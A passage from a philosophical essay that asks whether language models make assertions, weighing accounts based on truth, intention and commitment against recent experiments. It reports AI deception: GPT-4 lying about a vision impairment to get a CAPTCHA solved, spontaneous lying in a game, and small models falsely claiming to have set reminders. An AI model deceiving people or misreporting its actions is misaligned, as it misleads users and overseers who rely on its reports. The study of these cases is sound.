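Zheng and colleagues' main finding is that the models don't use their own judgments about what a speaker could say when they interpret what she said. Most of the Qwen models, the Gemma models and Haiku ruled out Moore's sentence in the skywalk case. Yet when they had to infer Robin's situation from her uttering the sentence, they included the skywalk case among the possibilities. Reasoning made this kind of mismatch more common. People might do something similar, since a hearer faced with an odd sentence has to make some sense of it. In their written reasoning,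 the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time, and none of the models used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers, though they caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

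None of this tests whether the models themselves make assertions, because every question was about Robin. A model could understand the rules of assertion without doing anything those rules apply to.

### What the results mean for the truth aim

The probes and interventions best support the reading that whatever produces a sentence must have the function of producing truths. Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots with this function would fit well with accounts of assertion as aiming at truth. But the experiments don't show that training preserved the relevant part of a network because it made the model's answers true. Liang and colleagues also found that training can weaken the connection between what a model represents internally and what it claims.

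The results on lying count against the claim that these chatbots were always trying to say something true. That doesn't help a critic much, because the speaker's-goal reading already fails for human liars. If the contradictions that Ren and colleagues found are lies, they support the weaker reading, which requires only that an asserter be able to aim at truth. A model that answers a neutral question correctly but gives a false answer under pressure would be more like Ibbieta, who chose to say something false, than like a parrot. If the model was only fitting its text to the setting, the results don't show that it can aim at truth.

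Zheng and colleagues' study is relevant to the reading that appeals to a rule only because it shows that models have learned a good deal about what asserting requires. A critic who thinks no such rule applies to a chatbot can accept all of the study's results.

These experiments are least informative about the purpose of assertion as a practice, which doesn't depend on what happens inside any one speaker. On Graham's account, speakers have to tell the truth often enough for hearers to keep believing them. GPT-4o's lie rate of 44.5% comes from prompts that people wrote to make models lie, so it is weak evidence of how often the model was right when people asked it ordinary questions, such as what the capital of Australia is.

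## Do language models meet the mental conditions on assertion?

Many philosophers think an assertion differs from a thermometer reading because of the speaker's state of mind. On their accounts, an asserter must have certain intentions or beliefs, or keep track of what her hearer believes. Someone who doubts that chatbots have such states can therefore deny, without mentioning truth, that they make assertions.

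### Intentions, beliefs and common ground

In "Meaning" (1957), Paul Grice asked what it is for a speaker to mean something on a particular occasion. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), he hoped to explain even the meanings of words in terms of what speakers mean by them. Applied to assertion, his account requires three intentions. When a woman tells her friend that Canberra is the capital of Australia, she intends him to believe it, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognises her intention. If she just left an atlas open where he would see it, he might form the same belief, but he would base it on the atlas, and she wouldn't have told him anything.

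On this account, example A is an assertion only if the chatbot intends the user both to believe that Canberra is the capital and to recognise that intention. The chatbot would need some way of representing the user's beliefs and its own intentions. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) describes how Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later refined the account. Their version still requires an intention about an intention, because a communicator intends to make certain assumptions more apparent to her hearer and also intends to make this very intention apparent to both of them.

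Other philosophers hold that an assertion expresses the speaker's belief. Since liars assert things they don't believe, a better version of this view requires only that the speaker be able to believe or disbelieve what she says. Bernard Williams relied on something like this in 1973, when he wrote that he should have put heavy scare quotes around "assertions" when describing an imagined machine. He thought our concept of assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". By his standard, the chatbot in example A would need a belief about Australia's capital and the ability to decide whether to reveal it, but it wouldn't need any thoughts about the user's mind.

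Robert Stalnaker treats an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground, which is roughly what all the parties to a conversation believe. Once a woman's friend has accepted that Canberra is Australia's capital, she can mention "the flight to the capital" without naming the city. A chatbot has a good record of what people have typed, but that doesn't settle what they accept. If a user replies "OK, whatever", the chatbot has to work out whether she now believes the answer or has just stopped arguing.

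Ibbieta, the prisoner who lied to the soldiers, meets all these conditions except the requirement that he believe what he says. He intends the soldiers to believe that his comrade is in the cemetery, and to believe it because he says so. He has a belief about where the man is and decides to say something else. He also proposes that everyone in the room take his claim for granted. So a speaker can meet the other mental conditions without trying to say anything true, and something without a mind, such as a thermometer, can have the function of showing the right temperature. A critic who says that chatbots lack the right intentions has therefore given up Borg's argument about plausibility for a different one.

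### Tiehen's argument from causation

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, doesn't deny that language models have intentions. He denies that they can have intentions about anyone's mental states. This lets him avoid the dispute about what an intention is. His argument goes as follows:

1. Language models can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. A theory of mind, meaning the ability to attribute mental states and use them to predict behaviour, is a theory about what mental states cause.
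3. So language models have no theory of mind and can't form intentions about what anyone believes.
4. To assert something, a speaker must intend to cause a belief in a hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that intention.
5. So language models don't assert anything.

He takes the claim about causation from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical treatment of causal inference. Church records from Murcia, in Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836 show that a day was 71% more likely to be wet if the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. Perhaps the prayers worked. The economists who studied the records think instead that droughts led people to pray and that droughts also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, the records show that

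P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

but someone who wants to cause rain by praying needs to know whether

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

where "do" means that somebody intervenes and makes the prayer happen. The first inequality doesn't imply the second, and collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help. Pearl concludes that a learner needs some causal assumptions that it didn't get from such data. Standard deep learning models, including language models, start without any.

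The claim about theory of mind comes from a leading view in psychology that people understand each other through an informal theory, with principles such as "belief and desire combine to cause action". Suppose someone tries to teach a machine what pain is by explaining that bodily damage causes pain and that pain causes anxiety. The machine can't learn what pain is from this explanation if it doesn't understand "causes".

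Tiehen imagines a church in Murcia that uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests. Whenever a user mentions a drought, the chatbot writes "Please God, make it rain." He grants that the words have their usual meaning, but thinks the chatbot isn't praying, because it has no idea that anybody might understand the words and respond to them.

### Can a model learn about causes?

Tiehen assumes Pearl's claim but acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic about causal reasoning in language models. Pearl's mathematical point is sound, but it concerns records of what happened together, and a model's training texts contain much more. Many describe experiments, in which people intervened, and many state what caused what. A model trained on the study of Murcia has been trained on the explanation as well as the correlation. Tiehen could reply that such a model learns only which words tend to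 accompany "cause". That may be right, but it is a general doubt about what a system can learn from text, and Pearl's mathematics doesn't establish it.

Post-training also weakens the argument. When developers reward a model for answers that pass an automatic check, the model learns from the effects of its own outputs as well as from passively observed data. This doesn't show that the model acquires a concept of causation, but the proof about passive data can't rule out this possibility.

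Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether a model can bring about a chosen belief in a character through its actions. The model controls where the characters and objects go, and the characters believe what they see. If the goal is for Liam to believe, falsely, that Ava is in the break room, the model could put them both there, send Liam out, and then move Ava somewhere else.

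GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 such tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. A change of setting, such as from a hotel to a military base, lowered its performance more than theirs. The comparison is rough because the people used a click-and-drag display and the models worked through text. All the models did better when the belief they had to produce was true. Some tasks involved beliefs about beliefs, which matter for Grice's nested intentions, and the newer models seemed to do no worse on these than on the simpler tasks.

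The experimenters told the models which six kinds of action were available, so the models didn't have to discover any causal relations. But they did have to use causal relations, by choosing an action for its effect on what somebody would believe. It is hard to see how a system could do this so often without some grasp of the difference between doing something and seeing it happen.

### Do models keep track of what others believe?

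Psychologists have long tested children's theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will predict that she will look in the basket. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 forty newly written tasks of this kind, on which it did about as well as six-year-olds. It also describes Tomer Ullman's reason for doubt. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5's answer did not reflect how this would change her belief.

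Tiehen admits that if the high scores reflected a real theory of mind, they would refute his argument, since six-year-olds obviously assert things. But he explains the scores by arguing that although mental states are hidden, the words for them appear openly in text. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", "pain" is there to be read just as "crying" is. A model could therefore learn which words go together and answer questions about Sally without inferring anybody's state of mind. He also proposes testing whether models constantly use an understanding of minds to lie, plead, threaten or bargain, as a system that really had one would. He thought there was little evidence that they did.

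An experiment in Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) comes close to this test. In a text game, 28 models read stories in which characters put objects in containers, moved them around, and entered and left the room. One character then had to say what was in a particular container, and a correct answer earned that character's team a point. Before the character answered, the model could tell or ask someone something and lose half a point, or pass without losing any. If its teammate had left the room before somebody replaced the ball in the box with a banana, the model should tell her, but it should pass if she had watched the replacement. When an opponent had to answer, it should keep quiet or lie.

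| | Tracking what others know or believe | Noticing its own ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Models older than GPT-5, choosing at once | No better than chance | No better than chance |
| Most recent models, choosing at once | As good as the human participants | Roughly chance |
| Best models, after written reasoning | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |

Models that reasoned first were also much better at choosing when to lie. They gave up half a point to mislead an opponent who had the right answer, and kept the half point when the opponent was already wrong. Ackerman describes the lying as spontaneous. It happened in a game with points, so it may be more like bluffing at cards than deceiving a user. The human comparison is also weak because it had only ten participants, recruited through online groups interested in AI alignment.

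Even so, associations between mental words don't easily explain the results, because the stories are about who moves what and who leaves the room. Models that chose immediately did worse when the stories included more changes in what a character knew, while adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect. This suggests that the models were tracking the characters' knowledge. Tiehen could say that a more complicated statistical process produced the results. But if that process registers who saw what and uses it to determine whom to tell and whom to deceive, it does much of what people use a theory of mind for.

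Grice's account also requires some grasp of intentions. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained probes to detect from a model's internal activity whether a person sharing something with it, such as a finished project, wanted recognition or criticism. The probes succeeded on all six models studied, but by default three of the models didn't act on the difference, and might criticise the work of somebody who wanted to celebrate finishing it. Here, too, information inside a network doesn't always guide what the model produces.

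The evidence makes it hard to deny that language models have something like a theory of mind, but it doesn't show that a chatbot uses this ability when it answers a simple question. A model that can work out what its opponents in a game believe might still produce "Canberra is the capital of Australia" without representing what the user believes or will come to believe, in which case its answer wouldn't be an assertion on Grice's account.

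### Are Grice's conditions too strong?

The same difficulty affects people. A commuter who tells a stranger the time probably doesn't think about whether the stranger will recognise her intentions. Williams and Bayne cite research suggesting that adults sometimes reason about other minds when they talk but more often rely on simpler cues. They also discuss a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She seems to be claiming, or nearly claiming, that she went to the zoo, yet children under three arguably can't form the nested intentions that Grice requires.

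A speaker who can intend to make a hearer believe something may still assert it without that intention. A pupil who tells her teacher in an oral exam that Canberra is the capital of Australia isn't trying to make the teacher believe it, since the teacher already does.

Defenders of Grice can say that the commuter's intentions are implicit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit intentions as connections between a speaker's internal representations and what she says. They propose that a speaker's intention to assert something consists in her thought that it is so explaining her words. This covers the commuter and perhaps the toddler, but it also makes the condition easier for a chatbot to meet. If a chatbot has an internal state that counts as the thought that Canberra is the capital, that state might well explain its answer. The condition is also too weak, since a person testing a microphone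 may choose her sentence because she believes it, and so meet the condition without asserting anything.

Grice's account excludes much ordinary human talk if the intentions it requires have to be explicit. If they can be implicit, critics of chatbots need another reason to say that the models lack them. Tiehen assumes without argument that an asserter must represent mental states. He concedes that his argument may fail if assertion is the expression of belief, because a speaker might be able to express a belief without having the concept of belief.

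### Having beliefs and intentions in part

Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, argues that the way developers build chatbots gives us no good reason to think they have beliefs or intentions. We can explain how a chatbot produces text by describing its probability calculations, and nobody thinks that an equation believes anything. But a system that calculates probabilities may also fit other descriptions, and the same objection applies to the claim that models only predict text. Connolly acknowledges that his position may beg the question against theories on which the mind is a kind of computation.

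Connolly also thinks it leaves a puzzle. If a user writes "I'm out of petrol" and a chatbot replies "There's a garage round the corner", the reply suggests that the garage is open and sells petrol. Grice explained such suggestions by appealing to what speakers and hearers believe about each other. Connolly observes that chatbots seem able to handle at least some of these suggestions, so either chatbots have more going on inside than their design suggests or Grice's explanation doesn't cover every case.

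Williams and Bayne hold that having a belief or an intention needn't be all or nothing. People disagree about whether deluded patients believe their delusions and whether animals and very young children have intentions, and perhaps none of these cases has a simple answer. Researchers have found truth directions inside language models, and changing these directions changes what the models produce. This is some evidence that the models have states resembling beliefs.

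There is less evidence about intentions. Williams and Bayne point to an experiment by Eric Todd and colleagues (2023), who found internal states in language models that represent tasks, such as translating into Spanish, giving the opposite of a word, or naming a country's capital. Todd's group could start or interrupt a task across a wide range of texts by manipulating these states, which they called function vectors. A function vector is a little like the shopper's list, since the model's behaviour has to fit the task and not the other way round.

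*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) provides a stricter standard, drawn from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who define intention as "choice with commitment". A woman who intends to be in Canberra by noon has to work out how to get there, rules out plans that would keep her in Sydney, and checks her progress. A function vector guides what a model does next, but the experiments that Williams and Bayne describe don't show that the model rejects conflicting tasks because of it or checks whether it has succeeded.

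A function vector also has the wrong content for Grice, who requires an intention about a hearer. The vector is directed at producing the name of a capital city, and the model might be in the same state while filling in a practice quiz that nobody will read. A model's written reasoning is a better place to look for such an intention. Cappelen and Dever recount a test in which GPT-4 asked a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When the testers prompted GPT-4 to explain its reasoning, it wrote, "I should make up an excuse for why I cannot solve CAPTCHAs." It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

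That looks like a plan to make somebody believe something. Tiehen is unconvinced, and agrees with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that GPT-4 acted less independently than popular accounts suggested. He accepts that the evidence would be much stronger if models regularly deceived people in pursuit of their goals. The contradictions that Ren and colleagues found when they put models under pressure might count as such evidence, though in some of their prompts the user had asked for the falsehood.

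### Cappelen and Dever's reversal

Cappelen and Dever think this procedure is backwards, and they start instead from what ChatGPT does. When we ask it for the capital of France, it answers. They argue that anything that answers a question performs an action, and anything that performs actions has intentions. On their view, ChatGPT therefore has intentions, whether or not anybody has found them in the network.

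A sceptic can use the same connection to argue the other way, that ChatGPT has no intentions and so doesn't answer questions. Cappelen and Dever compare this with a murder case. Suppose the evidence suggests that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that Smith doesn't own a gun. If the police have a signed confession, and the only reason to think Smith has no gun is that most people in the area don't, they should conclude that he probably has one. If their only evidence against him is that he owed Jones money, and a careful search has found no gun, they should start to doubt that he did it.

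The reversal is therefore a legitimate form of argument, but whether it succeeds depends on which side has the better evidence. If answering questions requires intentions, a chatbot can't be more likely to answer questions than to have intentions. Someone who is 95% sure that chatbots answer questions must then be at least 95% sure that they have intentions, while someone who is 90% sure that they lack intentions can be at most 10% sure that they answer questions. The requirement alone gives neither person a reason to change her mind.

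To support their view, Cappelen and Dever argue that people are extremely good at recognising minds, with a success rate they would put well above 99%. People don't mistake pavements for thinkers or their neighbours for machines. Even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that relied on simple rules, didn't fool people for long.

People's success in recognising that pavements and ELIZA lack minds is weak evidence of how well they would judge language models. Until recently, almost everything that could sustain a conversation was a person, so people could treat fluent speech as a sign of a mind and rarely be wrong. Developers have now trained machines on human writing until they produce similar text. Any of these machines that lacked a mind would still write fluently.

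The word "answer" is also ambiguous. In a weak sense, a chatbot answers a question if it displays a relevant and correct sentence in response, and everyone can observe that chatbots do this. In a stronger sense, answering is a speech act, and only this sense clearly requires intentions. Cappelen and Dever reply that people who say ChatGPT told them something aren't speaking loosely. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry will take it back if a friend asks whether refrigerators get angry, but someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it. However, a traveller who says the departure board told her which platform to use might stand by that too, without thinking the board has intentions.

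So the reversal begs the question if it starts from the claim that chatbots answer in the stronger sense, which the sceptic denies. Cappelen and Dever recognise this kind of problem when they say that someone trying to convince sceptics about the Loch Ness monster should start only from reports of sightings, not from sightings. By the same standard, they should start from the fact that people describe chatbots as answering questions. The argument is then only as good as people's judgment about an unfamiliar kind of machine.

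Cappelen and Dever have a stronger case against a sceptic who feels, without argument, that machines can't have intentions. Tiehen does offer an argument, and they accept that they would have to answer a substantial one directly, because the reversal wouldn't be enough. They also have a reply that doesn't use the reversal. If dolphins turned out to have a language, few people would insist on proof that dolphins have a theory of mind before accepting that they use it. The requirement that speakers have a theory of mind might be a mistake, in which case Tiehen could be right about what language models lack but wrong that they don't assert.

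## Do accounts based on rules, commitments and sanctions count language models as asserting?

Some philosophers think an utterance is an assertion mainly because of what the speaker becomes answerable for by making it. Her intentions and beliefs matter much less, much as someone who signs a lease without reading it still owes the rent. On these accounts, a chatbot could more easily count as asserting something, since nobody would have to show that it has intentions. We would still need to know whether a chatbot can be answerable for anything.

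### What an assertion commits a speaker to

Peirce compared asserting something to signing a contract or taking an oath. In a passage that Marsili quotes, he wrote that an assertion makes the speaker "liable to the penalties of the social law" if it is false and the speaker has no good excuse. Most of these penalties are informal. If a man tells a colleague the wrong time for a meeting, she may blame him and will probably check the next thing he tells her.

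The philosopher Robert Brandom turned this idea into a theory in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He holds that treating an utterance as an assertion means treating the speaker as having taken on a commitment. This commitment is a social status, which exists because members of a community treat one another as having it. Being the treasurer of a chess club is the same kind of status, and examining the treasurer's brain would not reveal it.

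The commitment that Marsili requires of an asserter combines two responsibilities, which he thinks philosophers have often confused. In his terms, accountability is being open to criticism if the claim is false, and discursive responsibility is having to defend the claim or take it back. A speaker can have either one without the other. A man at a staff dinner who says "I bet Maria and Luigi are in bed together right now" is only guessing, so he doesn't have to answer "How do you know?" But if he never invited Maria and had asked Luigi to stay late at the office, people are entitled to criticise him for suggesting something false. A student in a debating competition has to defend her side's thesis, but nobody is entitled to blame her if it is false.

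Brandom counts only a conflicting claim as a challenge, such as "No, Prospero brought a bottle of Chianti" in reply to "Prospero has brought some Prosecco." Marsili also counts questions such as "Is that true?" and uses them as a test for assertion. "How do you know?" is out of place after "Eat the damn cake!" because someone giving an order has made no claim to defend. This test separates example A from example C. A user can fairly ask a chatbot how it knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but anyone who asked that about a line in a school story would have misunderstood the story's purpose.

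Commitment still isn't enough for assertion. The philosopher Peter Pagin imagines a speaker who says, "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed." She has agreed to defend this proposition and to accept criticism if it is false, but she doesn't seem to have claimed that Socrates never existed. She could add "and in fact he did exist" without contradicting herself. Marsili largely shares this intuition, and his requirement that the speaker present the claim as true deals with such cases. On his full definition, a speaker asserts that *p* if and only if she

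1. utters an expression with the content *p*,
2. thereby presents *p* as true, and
3. thereby takes on both accountability and discursive responsibility for *p*.

If chatbots' outputs have meaning, example A meets the first condition. It also seems to meet the second, which requires only an act that is correct just when *p* is true, since anyone would call the answer wrong if the capital were Sydney. The third condition is harder to assess because Marsili leaves open whether a speaker has to take on the commitment knowingly and intentionally. He considers adding this requirement to exclude somebody who accidentally produces a meaningful sentence in a foreign language. A chatbot would then need intentions after all. If we leave the requirement out, we need another reason why a parrot that squawks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" isn't committed to anything.

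### What puts a rule in force for a speaker?

Accounts that define assertion by a rule, such as Williamson's knowledge rule, face a similar difficulty. Pagin pointed out that people can't play chess unless the rules of chess are in force, and that likewise nobody can assert anything unless the rule of assertion is in force and applies to the utterance. So a chatbot that says something it doesn't know has broken the rule only if the rule applied to that utterance.

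DeVilling assumes that the rule requiring justification for assertions applies to language models. When a model with no access to a calendar outputs that a meeting is at 3 p.m., he describes it as asserting this, claiming to know it, and violating the standards for doing so. But the model's lack of justification can't show that the rule applies to it, because a stopped clock also shows a time without any justification, and nobody accuses the clock of breaking a rule.

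Perhaps a speaker has to understand the rule. Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots may understand it implicitly, since their behaviour mostly conforms to the norms of assertion, and they cite Williamson among those who give reasons for requiring only implicit understanding. But the offside rule in football suggests that understanding isn't what matters. A player in her first match can be offside without having heard of the rule, while a commentator who understands it perfectly can't be, because he isn't playing. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested on Moore's paradox showed some knowledge of what Robin could assert, but they might, like the commentator, know the rule without being subject to it.

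A new football player is subject to the offside rule because she agreed to play, and Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, likewise makes accepting standards central to language. He holds that the standards for using language correctly are public and have authority, and that speakers must be able to dispute and negotiate that authority. Monti, following Habermas, similarly requires a participant to reflect on norms. A chatbot can write a paragraph disputing a norm, but it would probably do so on request whether or not it accepted any norms. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* describes a weaker relation, in which chatbots conform to linguistic conventions without participating in them. The paper argues that this is enough for their words to have meaning, and notes that philosophers dispute whether even human speakers follow the rules of language intentionally.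 If they don't, asserters shouldn't be required to accept the rules deliberately. Adults also start correcting children before the children have agreed to the rules of assertion.

That makes it more plausible that a rule is in force for a speaker when other people hold her to it. Brandom's idea that commitments depend on how a community treats its members also supports this. But being held to a rule must involve more than other people's annoyance. Users already complain when chatbots get things wrong, but drivers also swear at cars that won't start, and cars aren't subject to any rule about starting. Butlin and Viebahn propose what else being held to a rule involves.

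### Sanctions and the thermometer

*AI assertion* argues that because assertion is a social practice governed by norms, an asserter must be open to sanctions from the agents it deals with. As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn think this sanctionability requires three things:

- Hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

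Chatbots meet the first condition, because users can notice how often a chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself. Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots may also meet the second, because people's judgments of a model's credibility shape its answers during post-training. This sensitivity is slower than a person's. If colleagues stop believing a man in the morning, he can notice and be more careful by the afternoon. A chatbot can respond to a user's distrust within a conversation, but that distrust doesn't by itself change the network that answers everyone else.

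To show why the third condition is needed, Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People are tracking its credibility and it responds to this, yet it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. They conclude that an asserter must have interests that a loss of credibility can harm. They don't offer a theory of interests, but suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that chatbots do either. (The journal accepted their paper in April 2024, so they were judging the chatbots of that time.)

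Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks many things besides interests. It can't defend or explain a reading, switch from stating facts to telling a story, or understand what it displays. They expect that if an engineer gave it these abilities too, people would be less sure that it wasn't doing something like asserting.

Suppose instead that the thermometer can't do anything new but feels pain whenever its credibility falls. It then meets both of Butlin and Viebahn's requirements, since it has the function of matching the facts and has something to lose, but all it does is display a temperature. They could accept that it still doesn't assert anything, because they present their requirements as necessary for assertion, not sufficient. But if the thermometer doesn't assert anything even when it has something to lose, the original example is weak evidence that it failed to assert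 because it had nothing to lose.

Human cases don't settle the matter either. A dying witness who names her attacker makes an assertion, even though she has very little to lose if people later decide she was wrong. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that she is still the kind of being that others can sanction, or that she cares about being believed. Both replies are reasonable, but the first makes the condition depend on what kind of thing the speaker is, without requiring anything to be at stake on this occasion.

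### Does a speaker have to be a person?

David Schlangen, a computational linguist at the University of Potsdam, thinks that the kind of thing the speaker is decides the question. In a lecture, Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, argued roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to take on a commitment.
2. If breaking a supposed commitment can't have consequences for whoever made it, it isn't a commitment.
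3. Only a person, an individual with reasons to care for itself, can bear such consequences.
4. Language models aren't persons.
5. So language models don't assert.

He acknowledged that someone certain that language models assert could use the same link between assertion and personhood to conclude that they are persons. He denied that they are persons, partly because chatbots, unlike people, depend on others to maintain them and can be restored from backups. A person is also a single individual, whereas it is unclear whether "the chatbot" means one running copy or the model that all the copies share. Finally, a person is free and has rights and obligations, whereas a company owns a chatbot.

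Schlangen also considers what the hearer gets from an assertion. Suppose a friend tells a woman that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. If she repeats this and somebody demands a justification, she can pass the demand on to her friend, who took responsibility for the claim. A chatbot might convince her just as thoroughly, but she isn't entitled to rely on its word in this way because she can't hold it to what it said. Asking the chatbot to name its sources doesn't solve the problem, since the attribution may be as unreliable as the claim. The invented article in example B is one such attribution.

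The step from consequences to personhood is doubtful. A dog has reasons to look after itself, and its owner can punish it, but few people would call it a person. If step 3 requires only that the speaker can be harmed, it doesn't establish that assertion requires personhood. If it also requires freedom and obligations, Schlangen needs a separate argument that commitments depend on them. Some of the contrasts also seem irrelevant, since a woman whose doctors could restore her from a backup could presumably still tell them that her knee hurt.

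Arguably, chatbots do face consequences, because dissatisfied users leave and developers retrain the model. Schlangen replies that this gives only "some semblance of accountability", and only in aggregate. Being accountable only in aggregate doesn't by itself sharply distinguish chatbots from people, since a weather forecaster also gains or loses her reputation over many forecasts. The more important difference is that she minds losing it, which is Butlin and Viebahn's third condition.

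### Challenging example B

Suppose the user in example B can't find the article and asks the chatbot, "Are you sure this exists?" The chatbot says that it does and adds that it appeared in a special issue. When she replies that the journal never published that issue, the chatbot apologises, says that it can't verify the reference, and tells her not to cite it. It has defended its claim and then withdrawn it, which is what Marsili expects of an asserter. The defence was worthless, but a human bluffer might have given the same one.

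The next day she starts a new session, which carries over nothing from the old one, and complains about the false reference. In *Chatbot Apologies*, Buccella, D'Cruz and Magnus (2024) tried something similar with Microsoft Copilot. They opened a conversation by saying that it had given them a wrong answer the other day, which had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and asked what the topic had been. Buccella and colleagues argue that chatbots produce the words of an apology but aren't the kind of agents that can take responsibility.

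Losing the record doesn't cancel a commitment. A librarian who has forgotten recommending a book is still answerable for the recommendation, and a reader can show her the email. Similarly, the user could paste yesterday's exchange into the new session, and some chatbots keep notes between sessions. What is more troubling about Copilot's reply is that it would have been just as suitable if the whole complaint had been made up. To take something back, a speaker has to care whether she said it, or at least treat it as relevant, and Copilot apologised before finding out. (A polite shop assistant might do that too, on behalf of the shop.)

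The withdrawal also affects only one conversation. If a lecturer gives two classes a false reference and one class corrects her, she knows she has to tell the other class. A chatbot may withdraw a false reference for one user while producing it for another.

Williams and Bayne treat this kind of behaviour as one reason to take chatbot assertion seriously, though not as proof of it. People expect an asserter to defend her claims, explain her reasons, avoid blatantly contradicting herself, and retract claims that turn out to be unsupported. Advanced chatbots do all this imperfectly but impressively, and far better than a clock or a recorded message.

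They are right not to treat the chatbot's behaviour as proof of commitment, because a commitment concerns what a speaker ought to do, not what she does. A man who hangs up when someone questions his claim is still committed to it, while an actor who defends her character's claim through a whole scene isn't. So the chatbot's behaviour shows that it can do much of what a committed speaker should do, but not that it is obliged to do it.

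The objection that nothing is at stake for the chatbot doesn't settle the question either, because people can disagree about what criticism has to do to its target to count as holding it responsible. For Marsili, a speaker is accountable when other people may criticise her, even if the criticism does her no harm. Someone could accept his definition and hold that users may criticise a chatbot for a false claim although it has nothing to lose. Butlin and Viebahn would say that such criticism isn't a real sanction, and that a rule nobody can enforce against a speaker isn't in force for her.

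On Brandom's view, whether chatbots make assertions depends partly on how people come to treat them. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we can't make sense of our exchanges with chatbots without attributing responsibility to the chatbots themselves. Löhr thinks we must therefore either conclude that they don't really speak or broaden our notion of responsibility. People haven't yet settled on how to treat chatbots, since many users who complain about a chatbot's mistake would also say that they themselves should have checked.

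### Promises that chatbots can't keep

Experiments on promises provide more evidence about how chatbots handle commitments, although, as Zheng and colleagues note, a promise commits the speaker in a different way from an assertion. If a woman promises to book a room, she commits herself to doing something, but if she asserts that the room is free, she commits herself to that being true. She can also retract the assertion on her own, while normally only the person she made the promise to can release her from it.

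Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises that a system can't keep. Without a scheduling tool, a chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" won't run again until the user writes. The researchers gave four small models (8 to 14 billion parameters) 293 requests that invited such promises. When the models had no tools and no information about their own situation, 45.9% of their responses failed: in 37.2% the model made a promise it couldn't keep, and in 8.7% it said it had already done something it hadn't ("Done! Reminder set for 9 am.").

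This last kind of failure bears most directly on assertion. "Reminder set" describes the present, so if chatbots assert anything, it is a false assertion rather than a broken promise. The researchers therefore counted these claims separately. When the model drafted an email for a user, they also didn't count promises in the email as the model's own commitments.

A much more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of its responses and never claimed to have done something it hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol also did the judging, so the comparison is imperfect. Human labellers disagreed with some of its verdicts against the small models, but even on the most lenient reading of those disagreements, the small models' failure rate was at least 31.5%. More than half of the requests came from templates that the researchers wrote, and requests taken from real voice-assistant commands led to fewer failures.

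Telling the small models that they couldn't act between messages reduced their failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0%, so part of the problem was that they lacked information about what they could do. When the models had a scheduling tool, the same kind of information made no difference. Some still promised a reminder without using the tool to set one.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep track of whom they owe a promise to. In a simulated office chat, an assistant promises Alice to do something, such as book a room once the agenda is final. Somebody then cancels the request. The assistant should accept the cancellation if it comes from Alice or a colleague she has named to decide; otherwise, it should check with her.

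The six models made different mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller ones, carried out the promise in 69% of runs in which Alice had cancelled it directly. In one case it replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," and then booked the room. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs in which an unauthorised colleague cancelled it, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Forgetfulness explains some of these cases, because when nobody had cancelled the promise, the two models still dropped it in 31% and 17% of runs respectively.

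Stating the rule about who may cancel a promise helped the larger models, but the smaller ones still carried out cancelled promises. They needed information about whether a promise still held. When the researchers had five models keep a written record of their commitments, four stopped carrying out cancelled promises. A record of past claims might similarly help a chatbot answer for the invented reference in a new session.

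Wei and colleagues wrote the initial promise into the conversation, so their experiment shows how models handle a commitment attributed to them, not how they take one on. A model that kept perfect records would meet a practical requirement for being a committed speaker but, like the recalibrating thermometer, could still have nothing to lose when it failed.

### How the accounts compare

The accounts discussed so far lead to different conclusions about base models and chatbots, even given the same facts. In this table, "yes" and "no" show whether a system meets the account's condition. Meeting it isn't always enough for assertion.

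| Account | Condition on the speaker | Base model | Chatbot | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
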